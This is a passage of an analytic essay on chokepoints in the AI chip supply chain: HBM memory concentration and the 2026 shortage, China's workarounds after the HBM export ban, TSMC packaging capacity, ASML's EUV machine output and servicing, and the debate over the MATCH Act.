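The 2026 shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 3,900, equivalent to 2.6 equal-sized suppliers. That is a little less concentrated than in Akimitsu's calculation. But if the two Korean companies fail together, they count as one supplier with 83 percent of the market, and the index rises to about 7,200, equivalent to 1.4 equal-sized suppliers.

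Micron is American, but it makes less than 2 percent of its memory in the United States, according to CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. Micron plans to add HBM packaging in Singapore in the first half of 2027 and to ship from a new plant in Taiwan by mid-2027. The Taiwanese plant will reduce dependence on South Korea but increase dependence on Taiwan, where TSMC packages most accelerators.

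Rival memory makers also share equipment suppliers. The South Korean company Hanmi had a near-monopoly on bonding machines for HBM, and SK Hynix bought all of its bonders from Hanmi until late 2024. SK Hynix then placed a large order with a competitor, Hanwha, reportedly at a higher price. In April 2025 Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's factories. Patel and colleagues judged that without them, SK Hynix would within months, or even weeks, have been unable to ship its main products. Hanwha's machines had not yet arrived, and a batch from another maker, ASMPT, did not work for 12-layer HBM3E. SK Hynix placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers returned. A commercial dispute alone had put the largest HBM supplier at risk, although other bonder makers have since been working to end Hanmi's dominance.

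If SK Hynix lost half its output, the world would be short of a quarter of its HBM, and Samsung and Micron would have to raise production by about half to replace it. They could send existing stacks to different customers within weeks, if those customers had already qualified them, but this would only move the shortage. To make more, they would need to convert ordinary memory lines. Samsung has the most to convert, with 650,000 to 700,000 DRAM wafers a month, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). Even with the TSV machines already in place, the new wafers would take months to become accelerators. Epoch AI assumes five months in its model of Chinese production.

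Changing the specification takes even longer. In August 2026 Nvidia reportedly asked Samsung and SK Hynix for more eight-layer HBM4 (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). The two companies are aiming for volume shipments in the second quarter of 2027, at least seven months after the request (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*). Samsung's rise from 19 to 33 percent of the market suggests that one supplier can take over a good part of another's business in about a year. Samsung did this with existing factories and a product it had been trying to qualify for some time, so most such shifts would probably take longer.

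### The shortage of 2026

Ordinary memory has become much more expensive, while HBM prices fell over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Counterpoint attributes the fall to cheaper HBM3E and the late arrival of HBM4, Herald Business reports. Memory makers also sell much of their output under long-term agreements that set a minimum and a maximum price, and the prices in agreements signed early in the boom are now well below the market. So the HBM shortage has affected AI companies mainly by limiting how much they can buy. Counterpoint expects HBM prices to rise steeply in 2027, according to cnyes' *記憶體「三國」掀變局*.

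Buyers without such contracts have had less protection. In November 2025 the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 45 to 50 percent in one quarter and found that makers had almost no stock left, according to ZDNet Korea's *SK하이닉스, 3분기 연속 D램 점유율 1위 수성* (2025). Another research firm, Gartner, expected the combined price of DRAM and solid-state drives to rise 130 percent by the end of 2026. It also forecast that PC shipments would fall 10.4 percent and smartphone shipments 8.4 percent.

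Memory makers are supplying cloud companies first. SK Hynix and Samsung both said in January that they were prioritizing servers or AI products, and SK Hynix said that PC and phone makers were struggling to obtain memory. TechInsights estimates that about 97 percent of this year's HBM demand comes from the United States (박, 2026, *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다*). CSIS says that universities, smaller companies and even governments will find it harder to pay for computing. Car makers can't easily switch to whichever supplier has memory to spare, because they need a long time to approve a new part.

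Much of the coming output is already sold. SK Hynix sold all of its 2026 production in advance and, according to CSIS, stopped accepting new orders for its major memory products. Micron had sold all of its 2026 HBM4 capacity by January. According to Ganglani, SK Hynix also has long-term agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

SK Hynix's forecast of a shortage through 2030 is among the longest. Chey Tae-won, the chairman of its parent group, argued in March that wafer supply was more than 20 percent below demand and that securing more wafers takes at least four to five years (Tom's Hardware, *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*, 2026). Intel's chief executive, whose company doesn't sell HBM, expected no relief until 2028. The construction schedule fits 2028 better, since SK Hynix plans to finish a new HBM packaging plant at the end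 of 2027, and Samsung and Micron expect further capacity in 2028.

Both forecasts assume that AI spending holds up, and investors have doubts. In late October, SK Hynix's shares were down by just over half from their mid-year peak, even after a jump on record results. Memory makers built heavily in 2017 and were left with idle production lines when demand cooled in 2018 and 2019, which is one reason they were slow to expand this time.

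With order books this full, suppliers can do little to cover for one another. Suppose three suppliers together make 100 units a month and the largest, which makes 50, loses half its output. If the other two had been running at 80 percent of capacity, they could add 12.5 units and cover half the loss, but if they were already at full capacity, they could add nothing. A contract doesn't help a buyer whose supplier has stopped, because the other suppliers have promised their output to someone else.

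The AI industry's one remaining reserve is the memory made for other uses. Data centres take roughly 70 percent of world memory output, and makers could in principle divert wafers from phones and cars to HBM. The supply of TSV and bonding machines limits how fast they could do this.

### A strike that nearly happened

The most serious labour dispute of the period came in May 2026, when more than 48,000 Samsung employees, most of them in memory, planned to walk out for 18 days. They wanted a larger share of record profits after some SK Hynix workers earned bonuses of nearly 3,000 percent of base salary. Liu and Seo (2026) report in *AI turned Samsung into a $1 trillion company* that the unions and the company reached a tentative deal hours before the walkout was due to start.

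TrendForce had estimated that the strike could affect 3 to 4 percent of world DRAM supply. A complete 18-day halt at Samsung, with 38 percent of the market, would remove about 7.5 percent of a quarter's supply, so if the estimate refers to a quarter, it implies that the company would have kept about half its production going. Highly automated factories can run for a time with few staff, and a court had ordered the unions to protect materials and equipment. Reuters' *Samsung Electronics, union hold last-ditch talks to avert strike* (2026) also cites Korean media reports that some customers had warned they might refuse memory shipped during a strike because they couldn't be sure of its quality.

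The threat of a strike may have been enough to reduce Samsung's output. MegaObzor's *Samsung готовится приостановить производство памяти* relays Korean reports that the company began feeding fewer wafers into its lines before the strike date. Any loss was too small to show in Samsung's share of world DRAM revenue, which was 38.5 percent in the first quarter, 39 percent in the second and 38 percent in the third. Revenue is an imprecise measure of output when prices are rising so fast, but a large fall in production would probably have shown.

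*South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (Chen, 2026) reports that a strike by concrete drivers in June disrupted the construction of new Samsung and SK Hynix plants. Such a strike does not affect current production, but it delays the capacity that would end the shortage.

### China after the ban on HBM sales

On 2 December 2024 the United States announced controls on sales of advanced HBM to China, with full compliance due by the end of the month. The rule cut Chinese accelerator makers off from all three suppliers at once, but they had months of warning from American officials and the press. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that China acquired 13 million stacks in all, including 7 million that Samsung shipped between the announcement and the deadline. At eight stacks each, this was enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators.

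Huawei's output kept growing. It shipped about 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI's central estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, from these sources of memory:

| Source of memory | Ascend accelerators in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory without HBM, probably LPDDR | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

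Patel, Kourabi and colleagues forecast that Chinese-made HBM would support only 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators in 2026. They were close, but they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models and underestimated how far Huawei could get with it. Huawei uses slower memory in a version of its new Ascend 950 designed for prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt. Prefill handles many tokens together, so the processor does more arithmetic for each byte it reads and slow memory delays it less. The scarce HBM goes to a second version, which generates the answers.

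The largest row of the table is in some doubt. Epoch AI infers that the first version of the chip has no HBM, based on its speed and a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. Huawei describes the memory as its own type of HBM but doesn't say who makes it, and Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) lists a card with that chip as carrying 112 gigabytes of it.

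The number of accelerators also understates the ban's effect. The prefill version has half the memory speed of the 910C, and Huawei's 1.5 million units equal only about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, less than 4 percent of the computing power that Nvidia will ship this year. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues calculated that China could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all its processors. By that estimate, the ban reduced Huawei's potential output by about 70 percent. The true loss may be smaller, because the calculation depends on Chinese factories giving most of their advanced capacity to Huawei or improving their yields, and it appears in an article arguing for tighter controls. Chinese customers are also paying more because of the shortage. Reuters reports that Huawei and three other designers raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent.

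The stockpile worked as a buffer for well over a year. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026, which leaves domestic production and smuggling as the only sources of HBM.

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, is the main hope for replacing the imports. Patel, Xie and Bennett expected it to start mass production of HBM2, an old generation, in the first half of 2025 and to match Micron's TSV capacity by the end of that year. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume. CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E to Chinese chip designers, but in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. In October CXMT planned to begin limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of its chips were usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. At a yield of 25 percent, CXMT needs nearly three times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make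 the same number of usable chips.

More wafers will help China narrow the gap. Epoch AI uses a forecast in which CXMT devotes 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese factories, and 11 times as much in 2028. Despite heavy state support, China has therefore found no full replacement two years after the ban and probably won't have one after four. A country that could freely buy the best equipment would recover sooner. Zakaria (2025) traces how export controls separately hold back CXMT's memory dies, base die and packaging in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*.

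### Making do with less HBM

Nvidia, which buys more HBM than anyone, is also redesigning its products around the shortage. The simplest change is to use shorter stacks, which are easier to bond and cool. Ninety-six memory dies make eight 12-layer stacks or 12 eight-layer stacks. SK Hynix told investors in October that this is a way to get more stacks from the same capacity. But each shorter stack holds a third less memory, so the total rises only as much as yields improve.

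A bigger change is to give each accelerator less memory. Nvidia originally planned about 1,000 gigabytes of HBM for its Rubin Ultra accelerator, but it has tested designs with as little as 192, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. The same HBM would then serve about five times as many accelerators. This lowers the memory needed per unit in the fixed-proportions formula. A designer can make that change for the next product, but a packaging plant can't make it alone during a disruption. However, a model whose weights fill 1,000 gigabytes would need six of the 192-gigabyte accelerators instead of one, and the six would have to keep exchanging data. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, points out that cloud companies may have to reconsider how many GPUs they need for large models.

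Other accelerators don't use HBM. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 uses graphics memory and has about the same memory speed as Huawei's prefill chip, 1.6 terabytes a second. With the 100-gigabyte model, that allows 16 tokens a second for one user instead of 40. Some chips for running small models use LPDDR, the memory found in phones. These substitutes would help if something went wrong with the TSVs or the bonding machines, but much less if memory factories stopped, because graphics and phone memory are also DRAM, mostly from the same three companies.

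Software changes can relieve a memory shortage fastest, because they also work on accelerators already in data centres. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the space a model takes up and doubles how many times per second the accelerator can read it, usually with some loss of accuracy. Patel, Xie and Bennett observe that developers make less effort to save memory whenever a new generation of hardware brings more of it, build larger models until it is full, and then have to save memory again. If so, software has the most room to reduce memory use when memory is plentiful. After two years of shortage, developers have probably used many of the easy savings already.

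### Packaging and the dependence on Taiwan

In CoWoS, TSMC's packaging process, a layer called the interposer connects the chips and sits on a larger base called the substrate. The original version uses a single sheet of silicon as the interposer. These sheets have become hard to make as accelerators have grown, so TSMC's newer version, CoWoS-L, embeds small silicon bridges only where two chips need to exchange data.

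A packaging mistake is expensive because it can waste good processors and eight good stacks of HBM, so customers have a strong reason to stay with the most reliable packager. TrendForce expects CoWoS-L to remain the main method for AI chips until 2028 because it is mature and has a high yield (蘇, 2026, *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？*).

TSMC is expanding its CoWoS packaging capacity quickly, but demand is also growing quickly. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) cites Taiwanese press reports that capacity will reach 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028. The 2026 figure is higher than the forecasts Epoch AI collected. 半导体行业观察's *谁在抢CoWoS？* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that major customers will need 1.38 million wafers in 2026 and 2.68 million in 2027, or about 115,000 and 224,000 a month. If capacity grows steadily, it will reach only about 195,000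 a month by the end of 2027, so packaging could again limit production once memory becomes easier to get. Nvidia accounts for 56 percent of the forecast demand in 2026 and 45 percent in 2027.

All of TSMC's advanced packaging is in Taiwan. The company makes advanced processors in Arizona but has to fly the wafers to Taiwan for packaging, so the American factory doesn't yet protect customers from a disruption on the island. TSMC plans two packaging plants in Arizona. Taiwanese firms such as ASE and SPIL are taking some of the orders TSMC can't fill, which adds capacity but does little to reduce the regional risk.

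Intel is the main alternative supplier with plants elsewhere. Its packaging method, EMIB, embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate and needs no large interposer. The standard version had to route power around the bridges, which limited it to less demanding chips. A new version, EMIB-T, sends power up through the bridges and supports HBM4. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB-T packaging technology set for fab rollout this year* cites analysts who put the cost of EMIB in the low hundreds of dollars per chip, compared with $900 to $1,000 for CoWoS on an accelerator like Rubin.

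Intel's capacity is still small. The Taiwanese estimates put it at the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028, about a sixth of TSMC's planned total by then. Intel will also have sold much of that capacity before any emergency. It seems best suited to the custom accelerators of companies such as Google and Amazon. A designer moving an existing Nvidia-class product there would first have to redesign the package and qualify it again.

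## Lithography machines and other factory equipment

ASML makes all of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits, whereas HBM and packaging each have at least one alternative supplier, however small. TSMC uses EUV machines to make processors and the large memory makers use them to make DRAM, so a long stoppage at ASML would eventually limit the supply of both main parts of an accelerator.

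### How an EUV machine works

The narrowest line a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

line width = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in good conditions. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which shine light through a film of water, have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, so they print lines of about 43 nanometres. A standard EUV machine has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12 nanometres. Names such as "3-nanometre process" are product labels and don't match the size of any feature on the chip.

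Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. To make the light, a laser hits droplets of molten tin three times each. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, explains that the first two pulses spread the droplet into the right shape and the third makes it give off EUV light. A curved mirror gathers this light, and other mirrors direct it onto the mask, a mirror that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. More mirrors shrink the pattern and focus it on the wafer.

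Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon and reflects at best about 70 percent of the light. After ten reflections only about 3 percent is left (0.7¹⁰), which is one reason the source needs such a powerful laser. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions while the light scans a rectangle of 26 by 33 millimetres, and then the wafer shifts to the next rectangle. Successive layers of the chip must line up to within about 3 nanometres.

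Zeiss is the only supplier of the mirrors in ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and Trumpf is the only supplier of the laser. Both companies are German. ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in the United States. In 2022 ASML had more than 700 suppliers, about 200 of them difficult or impossible to replace, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Svět hardware. A complex lens could take a year to make.

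The supply of other factory equipment is almost as concentrated. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the coating tracks used with EUV machines. A track spreads a light-sensitive chemical on the wafer before exposure and develops the pattern afterwards. It feeds wafers directly to the lithography machine, so a broken track stops that machine too. Lasertec, also Japanese, has long been the only company selling machines that inspect patterned masks with EUV light. Losing Lasertec's machines would do less immediate harm, since a factory could keep printing from masks it had already checked and could look for faults on test wafers instead. New chip designs would probably suffer first.

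### ASML's capacity

Standard EUV machines are also called low-NA machines, to distinguish them from a newer high-NA type. The table below shows the capacity that ASML (2026) set out in July, with percentages converted into numbers of machines.

| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | DUV immersion machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about 65 | about 130 |
| 2027 (planned) | about 85 | about 170 |
| 2028 (under study in July) | about 110 | about 220 |

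Three months later, in October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, acknowledged that supply would still fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028. He had told shareholders in April that the company would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports that ASML may add perhaps a dozen EUV machines to the 110 for 2028. The first part of its new Dutch campus won't open until 2029.

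ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter, according to *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026). *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives 18 months to two years as the typical lead time for chipmaking equipment, so most machines arriving now were ordered around 2025. Some customers want to order for 2029 and 2030, but ASML isn't accepting those orders yet.

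Sources disagree about what limits production. In July, *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck* (Li, 2026) described the supply of optics as a critical constraint that Zeiss was expanding its German factories to relieve. In September, JPMorgan analysts met ASML's finance chief and concluded that the limit was how fast ASML could assemble machines, according to Sterling's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*. Fouquet said in October that ASML's suppliers, including Zeiss, were not the limiting factor, though he had a reason to reassure investors. All three accounts may have been right at the time, because Zeiss has been expanding and the slowest step can change. If ASML speeds up assembly, optics could easily become the limit again.

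Past forecasts of ASML's output have been both too high and too low. Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand* reported in 2022 that the company planned an annual capacity of 90 EUV machines by 2025 or 2026. StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) puts this year's growth in shipments at more than 45 percent, which implies that ASML shipped only about 45 machines in 2025. Orders had been weak, and neither ASML nor its suppliers wanted to build for customers who might not order. Earlier this year, Patel expected ASML to make a little over 100 machines a year by 2030 even if it expanded very aggressively. ASML's current plan would reach that number by 2028.

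TSMC said in July that it did not expect a lack of equipment to limit its expansion. It orders machines early and in large numbers, so smaller customers and those that order later are more likely to face shortages.

### If ASML delivered nothing for six months

If ASML had to stop shipping EUV machines for half of 2027, chipmakers would receive about 42 fewer than the 85 planned for that year. Patel estimates that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines before the 2026 deliveries. Adding 65 for 2026 and 85 for 2027 gives 400 to 450 at the end of 2027, so the stoppage would leave the world with 9 to 11 percent fewer machines than planned. The loss of printing capacity would be somewhat larger, because new machines are faster than old ones.

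Missing lithography machines would begin to reduce the supply of new accelerators about a year after they should have arrived. ASML has to take each machine apart, fly it to the customer in pieces, rebuild it and test it again, which takes many months. A wafer then needs another five to eight months to become an accelerator.

If ASML lost six months of assembly, it would need three and a half years to replace the 42 missing machines by building a dozen extra a year. If only one component were missing, though, ASML could keep building the rest of each machine and finish them quickly once the part arrived. It can also ship sooner by doing some tests at the customer's factory instead of its own, as it did in 2022.

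The newer high-NA machines offer little protection, because ASML makes both them and the older type, and Zeiss makes the mirrors for both. The high-NA machines have an NA of 0.55 and cost about $400 million each, and Intel already uses them for some layers of a laptop processor. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel has qualified the same layers on both types of machine, which gives it some flexibility inside the factory.

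### How many machines a gigawatt needs

Companies often measure AI computing power by the electricity it consumes. Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, estimates that making the chips for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators takes about 3.5 EUV machines working for a year. By his figures, a gigawatt needs 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre processors, 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre chips and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time completes about 590,000 passes a year, so 2 million passes in a year would require about 3.4 machines.

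Several of these numbers are open to question. SemiAnalysis has elsewhere given 30 to 35 passes for a 3-nanometre wafer. The Dutch Investors, in *Inside ASML*, report from a factory tour that EUV machines run 80 to 85 percent of the time. Frederick Chen, in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, considers SK Hynix's plan to print five EUV layers on an extra 100,000 DRAM wafers a month. With 20 machines, each would have to complete only 25,000 passes a month, about half of what Patel assumes. That is the minimum needed to meet the target, and the machines may be capable of more. The table changes one assumption at a time.

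| Assumption | EUV machines per gigawatt a year |
|---|---|
| Patel's figures | 3.4 |
| Machines run 80 percent of the time | 3.8 |
| 30 to 35 passes per 3-nanometre wafer | 4.3–4.8 |
| 25,000 passes per machine a month | 6.7 |

Given this range, the 42 machines lost in the example could have supported 6 to 12 gigawatts of new accelerators a year if they had all been used for AI chips. Patel expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026. The actual loss to AI would be smaller because many EUV machines print chips for phones and computers, and chipmakers could give AI companies a larger share of the remaining capacity. Patel thinks this shift towards AI is nearly complete, now that Nvidia is the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix.

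A gigawatt of data centre capacity costs roughly $50 billion and depends on 3.5 of ASML's EUV machines, which together cost about $1.2 billion. AI companies could therefore pay far more for the machines, but a higher price wouldn't produce more mirrors or trained assemblers in the short run.

Older factories could provide some extra supply. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested going back to 7-nanometre chips, which chipmakers can print with DUV machines. Dylan Patel replied that this might happen if computing power became valuable enough. He expected the chips to cost more, use more power and perform worse than a simple comparison of arithmetic speeds would suggest.

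### The Berlin fire of January 2022

ASML has already lost part of its production to a fire. According to Data Center Dynamics, an automatic cleaning system caught fire at the company's Berlin plant on the night of 2 January 2022, and the fire burned about 200 square metres. The plant makes wafer tables and clamps, mask holders and mirror blocks (ASML, 2022), which are parts of every lithography machine that ASML builds.

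Within five days of the fire, ASML had restarted production in some of the affected areas. It quickly resumed making components for DUV machines, but the fire had also damaged part of the area that made wafer clamps for EUV machines. Tom's Hardware's *Fire at ASML Could Disrupt EUV Fab Tool Supply* warned that a long interruption would affect chipmakers. At the time, ASML planned to ship 55 EUV machines in 2022 and estimated that a factory for advanced processors needed 9 to 18 of them.

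On 19 January, ASML (2022) said it could manage the consequences of the fire without a significant effect on the year's output. In April, Svět hardware's *ASML dokáže letos splnit jen 60 procent objednávek na DUV* reported that ASML still planned 55 EUV machines for 2022, up from 42 in 2021. A plan is weaker evidence than a count of deliveries, but a serious shortage of clamps would probably have forced ASML to lower it by then. ASML could meet only 60 percent of DUV orders that year, but it had been short of capacity before the fire, so the shortfall is not evidence of lasting damage.

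The fire destroyed a small part of one plant. It showed that ASML could absorb a few weeks of disruption to an important component, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if Zeiss or Trumpf stopped production for six months.

### A halt in parts, software and service

Losing ASML's maintenance service would cut current chip production, unlike losing access to new machines. ASML stations engineers at its customers' factories to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns. Even with this help, EUV machines stand idle for several hours a day on average. DUV machines run more than 95 percent of the time, according to The Dutch Investors.

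Reliability has improved, partly because ASML made its machines easier to repair. According to AnandTech, EUV machines ran only about 75 percent of the time in 2019, but replacing a faulty mirror took 8 to 10 hours on the newest model at the time, down from 48.

Stocks of spare parts protect factories from short delays. ASML keeps parts near its customers and delivers more than 99 percent of requested parts within 24 hours. TRUMPF runs a parts warehouse close to ASML and trains ASML's staff to do over 95 percent of the service work on TRUMPF's lasers. With deliveries this fast, chipmakers have little reason to keep large stocks of their own, although the big ones probably hold some critical parts.

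How long a factory could run without service depends mostly on how often machines fail in ways that its own staff can't repair. If a fraction f of the working machines fails for good each month, the share still running after t months is

share running = (1 − f)^t

If 2 percent of the working machines failed each month, 78 percent would still be running after a year. At 5 percent a month, 54 percent would be, and at 10 percent, only 28 percent. Staff could slow the decline by taking parts from broken machines. Some machines might also keep running but no longer print accurately enough, so the output of usable chips might fall sooner than the number of running machines.

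The published estimates concern China, where governments have considered deliberately stopping the servicing of machines. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* cites unnamed experts who think that advanced tools in Chinese factories would be inoperable within a year. About a fifth of the remaining machines would have to fail every month for nearly all of them to stop by then. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says that yields would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months, but gives no source. Both estimates mainly concern DUV machines. EUV machines need more maintenance and would probably fail sooner, perhaps within months, but nobody has published the data needed to calculate how long they would last.

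Experience with other equipment gives reason to doubt that chip production would collapse quickly if lithography machines went unserviced. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service their machines in China's advanced factories, yet those factories are still producing. However, Chinese companies make good substitutes for some of that equipment, but not for lithography machines. When Hanmi withdrew its engineers from SK Hynix in 2025, analysts expected trouble within weeks or months, but the two companies settled before that prediction could be tested.

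Software could stop the machines much faster. Evertiq's *ASML* cites a Bloomberg report that ASML told the Dutch government it could disable its EUV machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. The article argues that the machines would soon stop anyway, because the specialists who maintain them would be unlikely to stay.

A service halt would also end the upgrades that make older machines faster. Service and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion of ASML's €11.7 billion in third-quarter sales, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Because new machines are scarce, chipmakers are relying on these upgrades for part of their growth.

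### China without EUV

China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, when the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale there. This is the longest real test of losing access to new EUV machines. Chinese chipmakers had none at the time, so their output didn't fall when the ban began. They could also still buy DUV machines and have them serviced.

China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, according to *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* in the Hindustan Times. Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, IO+ reports.

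The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses these machines to print advanced chips by multi-patterning. It splits a dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and prints them in turn, so that the lines of one exposure fall between those of another. SMIC used this method for the 7-nanometre processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and now uses it for Huawei's Ascend 950 accelerators. CXMT began mass-producing a new generation of DRAM with the same method in September, according to VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”*.

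Every extra exposure takes machine time and increases the chance of misalignment. Industry insiders put the yield at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80 percent. At the same wafer cost, each working chip would cost twice as much, or 2.6 times as much if the extra steps made the wafer 30 percent more expensive. SMIC would also need twice as many wafers for the same number of chips, which would take up more of its DUV machines' capacity and wear them out faster.

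Money can cover this gap for a while, and China's government and Huawei have been willing to spend it. The shortage of HBM now limits Huawei's output more than the shortage of processors does, so better lithography alone would add little to Chinese AI computing this year. It would matter more for the next generations of chips. David Dai of the brokerage Bernstein says Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. TSMC, meanwhile, has moved from 7 nanometres to 5, 3 and 2.

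China's own lithography industry is far behind. It makes only about five DUV machines a year, VietTimes reports, and at that rate it would need nearly 70 years to replace the ones it has bought from ASML. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Patel also thinks China may have some EUV machines by the end of the decade. Even then, it would have to make them reliable and build them in quantity. ASML shipped EUV machines for several years before chipmakers began using them for mass production.

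After seven years, China has not replaced EUV, but it has kept its chip industry growing and makes accelerators in large numbers. A sudden loss of EUV in Taiwan or South Korea would be harder to work around. TSMC and the Korean memory makers have designed their newest chips for EUV and would have to redesign them. They would also need many more DUV machines, and ASML can't meet demand for those either.

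### Rules on machines and servicing

The Netherlands extended its controls from EUV to the best DUV machines in 2023. The United States last made a substantial change to its equipment controls in December 2024, when it also restricted HBM. It bars American companies from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but the Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so, even for machines they can no longer sell there.

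Congress may soon close that gap with the MATCH Act, which would press allies to adopt American restrictions and, if they refused, extend American jurisdiction to foreign machines that contain American technology. The version introduced in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), covers every DUV immersion machine and the tools that make through-silicon vias for HBM. It gives allies 150 days to adopt the restrictions, with a possible 90-day extension. Its definition of servicing includes repairs, software updates, training and remote advice. It exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, where Samsung and SK Hynix both make memory.

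In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that companies would now need an American licence to service restricted machines, whereas the earlier text banned servicing outright. The bill's effect would therefore depend on how many licences the government granted.

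Supporters of the MATCH Act see lithography as the part of the chip industry that China is least able to replace. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) argues that the bill would close the gap between American and allied controls. Restrictions on servicing are central to this argument because China has already stockpiled so many machines. ChinaTalk adds that the current situation is unfair to American toolmakers, which have given up service revenue in China while their Dutch and Japanese competitors continue to earn it.

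ChinaTalk nevertheless doubts that Chinese factories would stop. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire local engineers in China, who could do the same work for new employers at higher pay. Parts would be a bigger problem. A DUV machine regularly needs a new laser, and ChinaTalk finds it unclear whether the bill would still let laser makers such as ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton deliver one. The Chinese company RSLaser might eventually provide a replacement. ChinaTalk thinks that if ASML's machines did fail, advanced chipmaking in China could stop for some years.

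The Dutch government objects that it should decide its own export controls, and the European Commission agrees. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the usual estimate at $1 billion to $1.5 billion for lost service revenue, and up to $9 billion for all sales to China. Dassen's figure would be more than €6 billion this year, so it probably includes sales of new machines that customers wouldn't buy without service. ASML could sell some of those machines to other buyers while they are in short supply, which would reduce the loss for the next two years.

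Critics also expect the bill to help China's toolmakers. Bernstein estimates that their share of equipment sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter this year. Engineers who no longer had to worry about losing ASML's service could take its machines apart and copy them. The bill would also affect ordinary chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which are used in cars and household electronics, and it needs DUV machines to expand production. New Chinese memory factories, which might otherwise ease the worldwide shortage, would also have trouble getting equipment.

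China could retaliate by further restricting exports of raw materials such as rare earths. This year it also adopted decrees under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML might be unable to obey both the sanctions and Chinese law.

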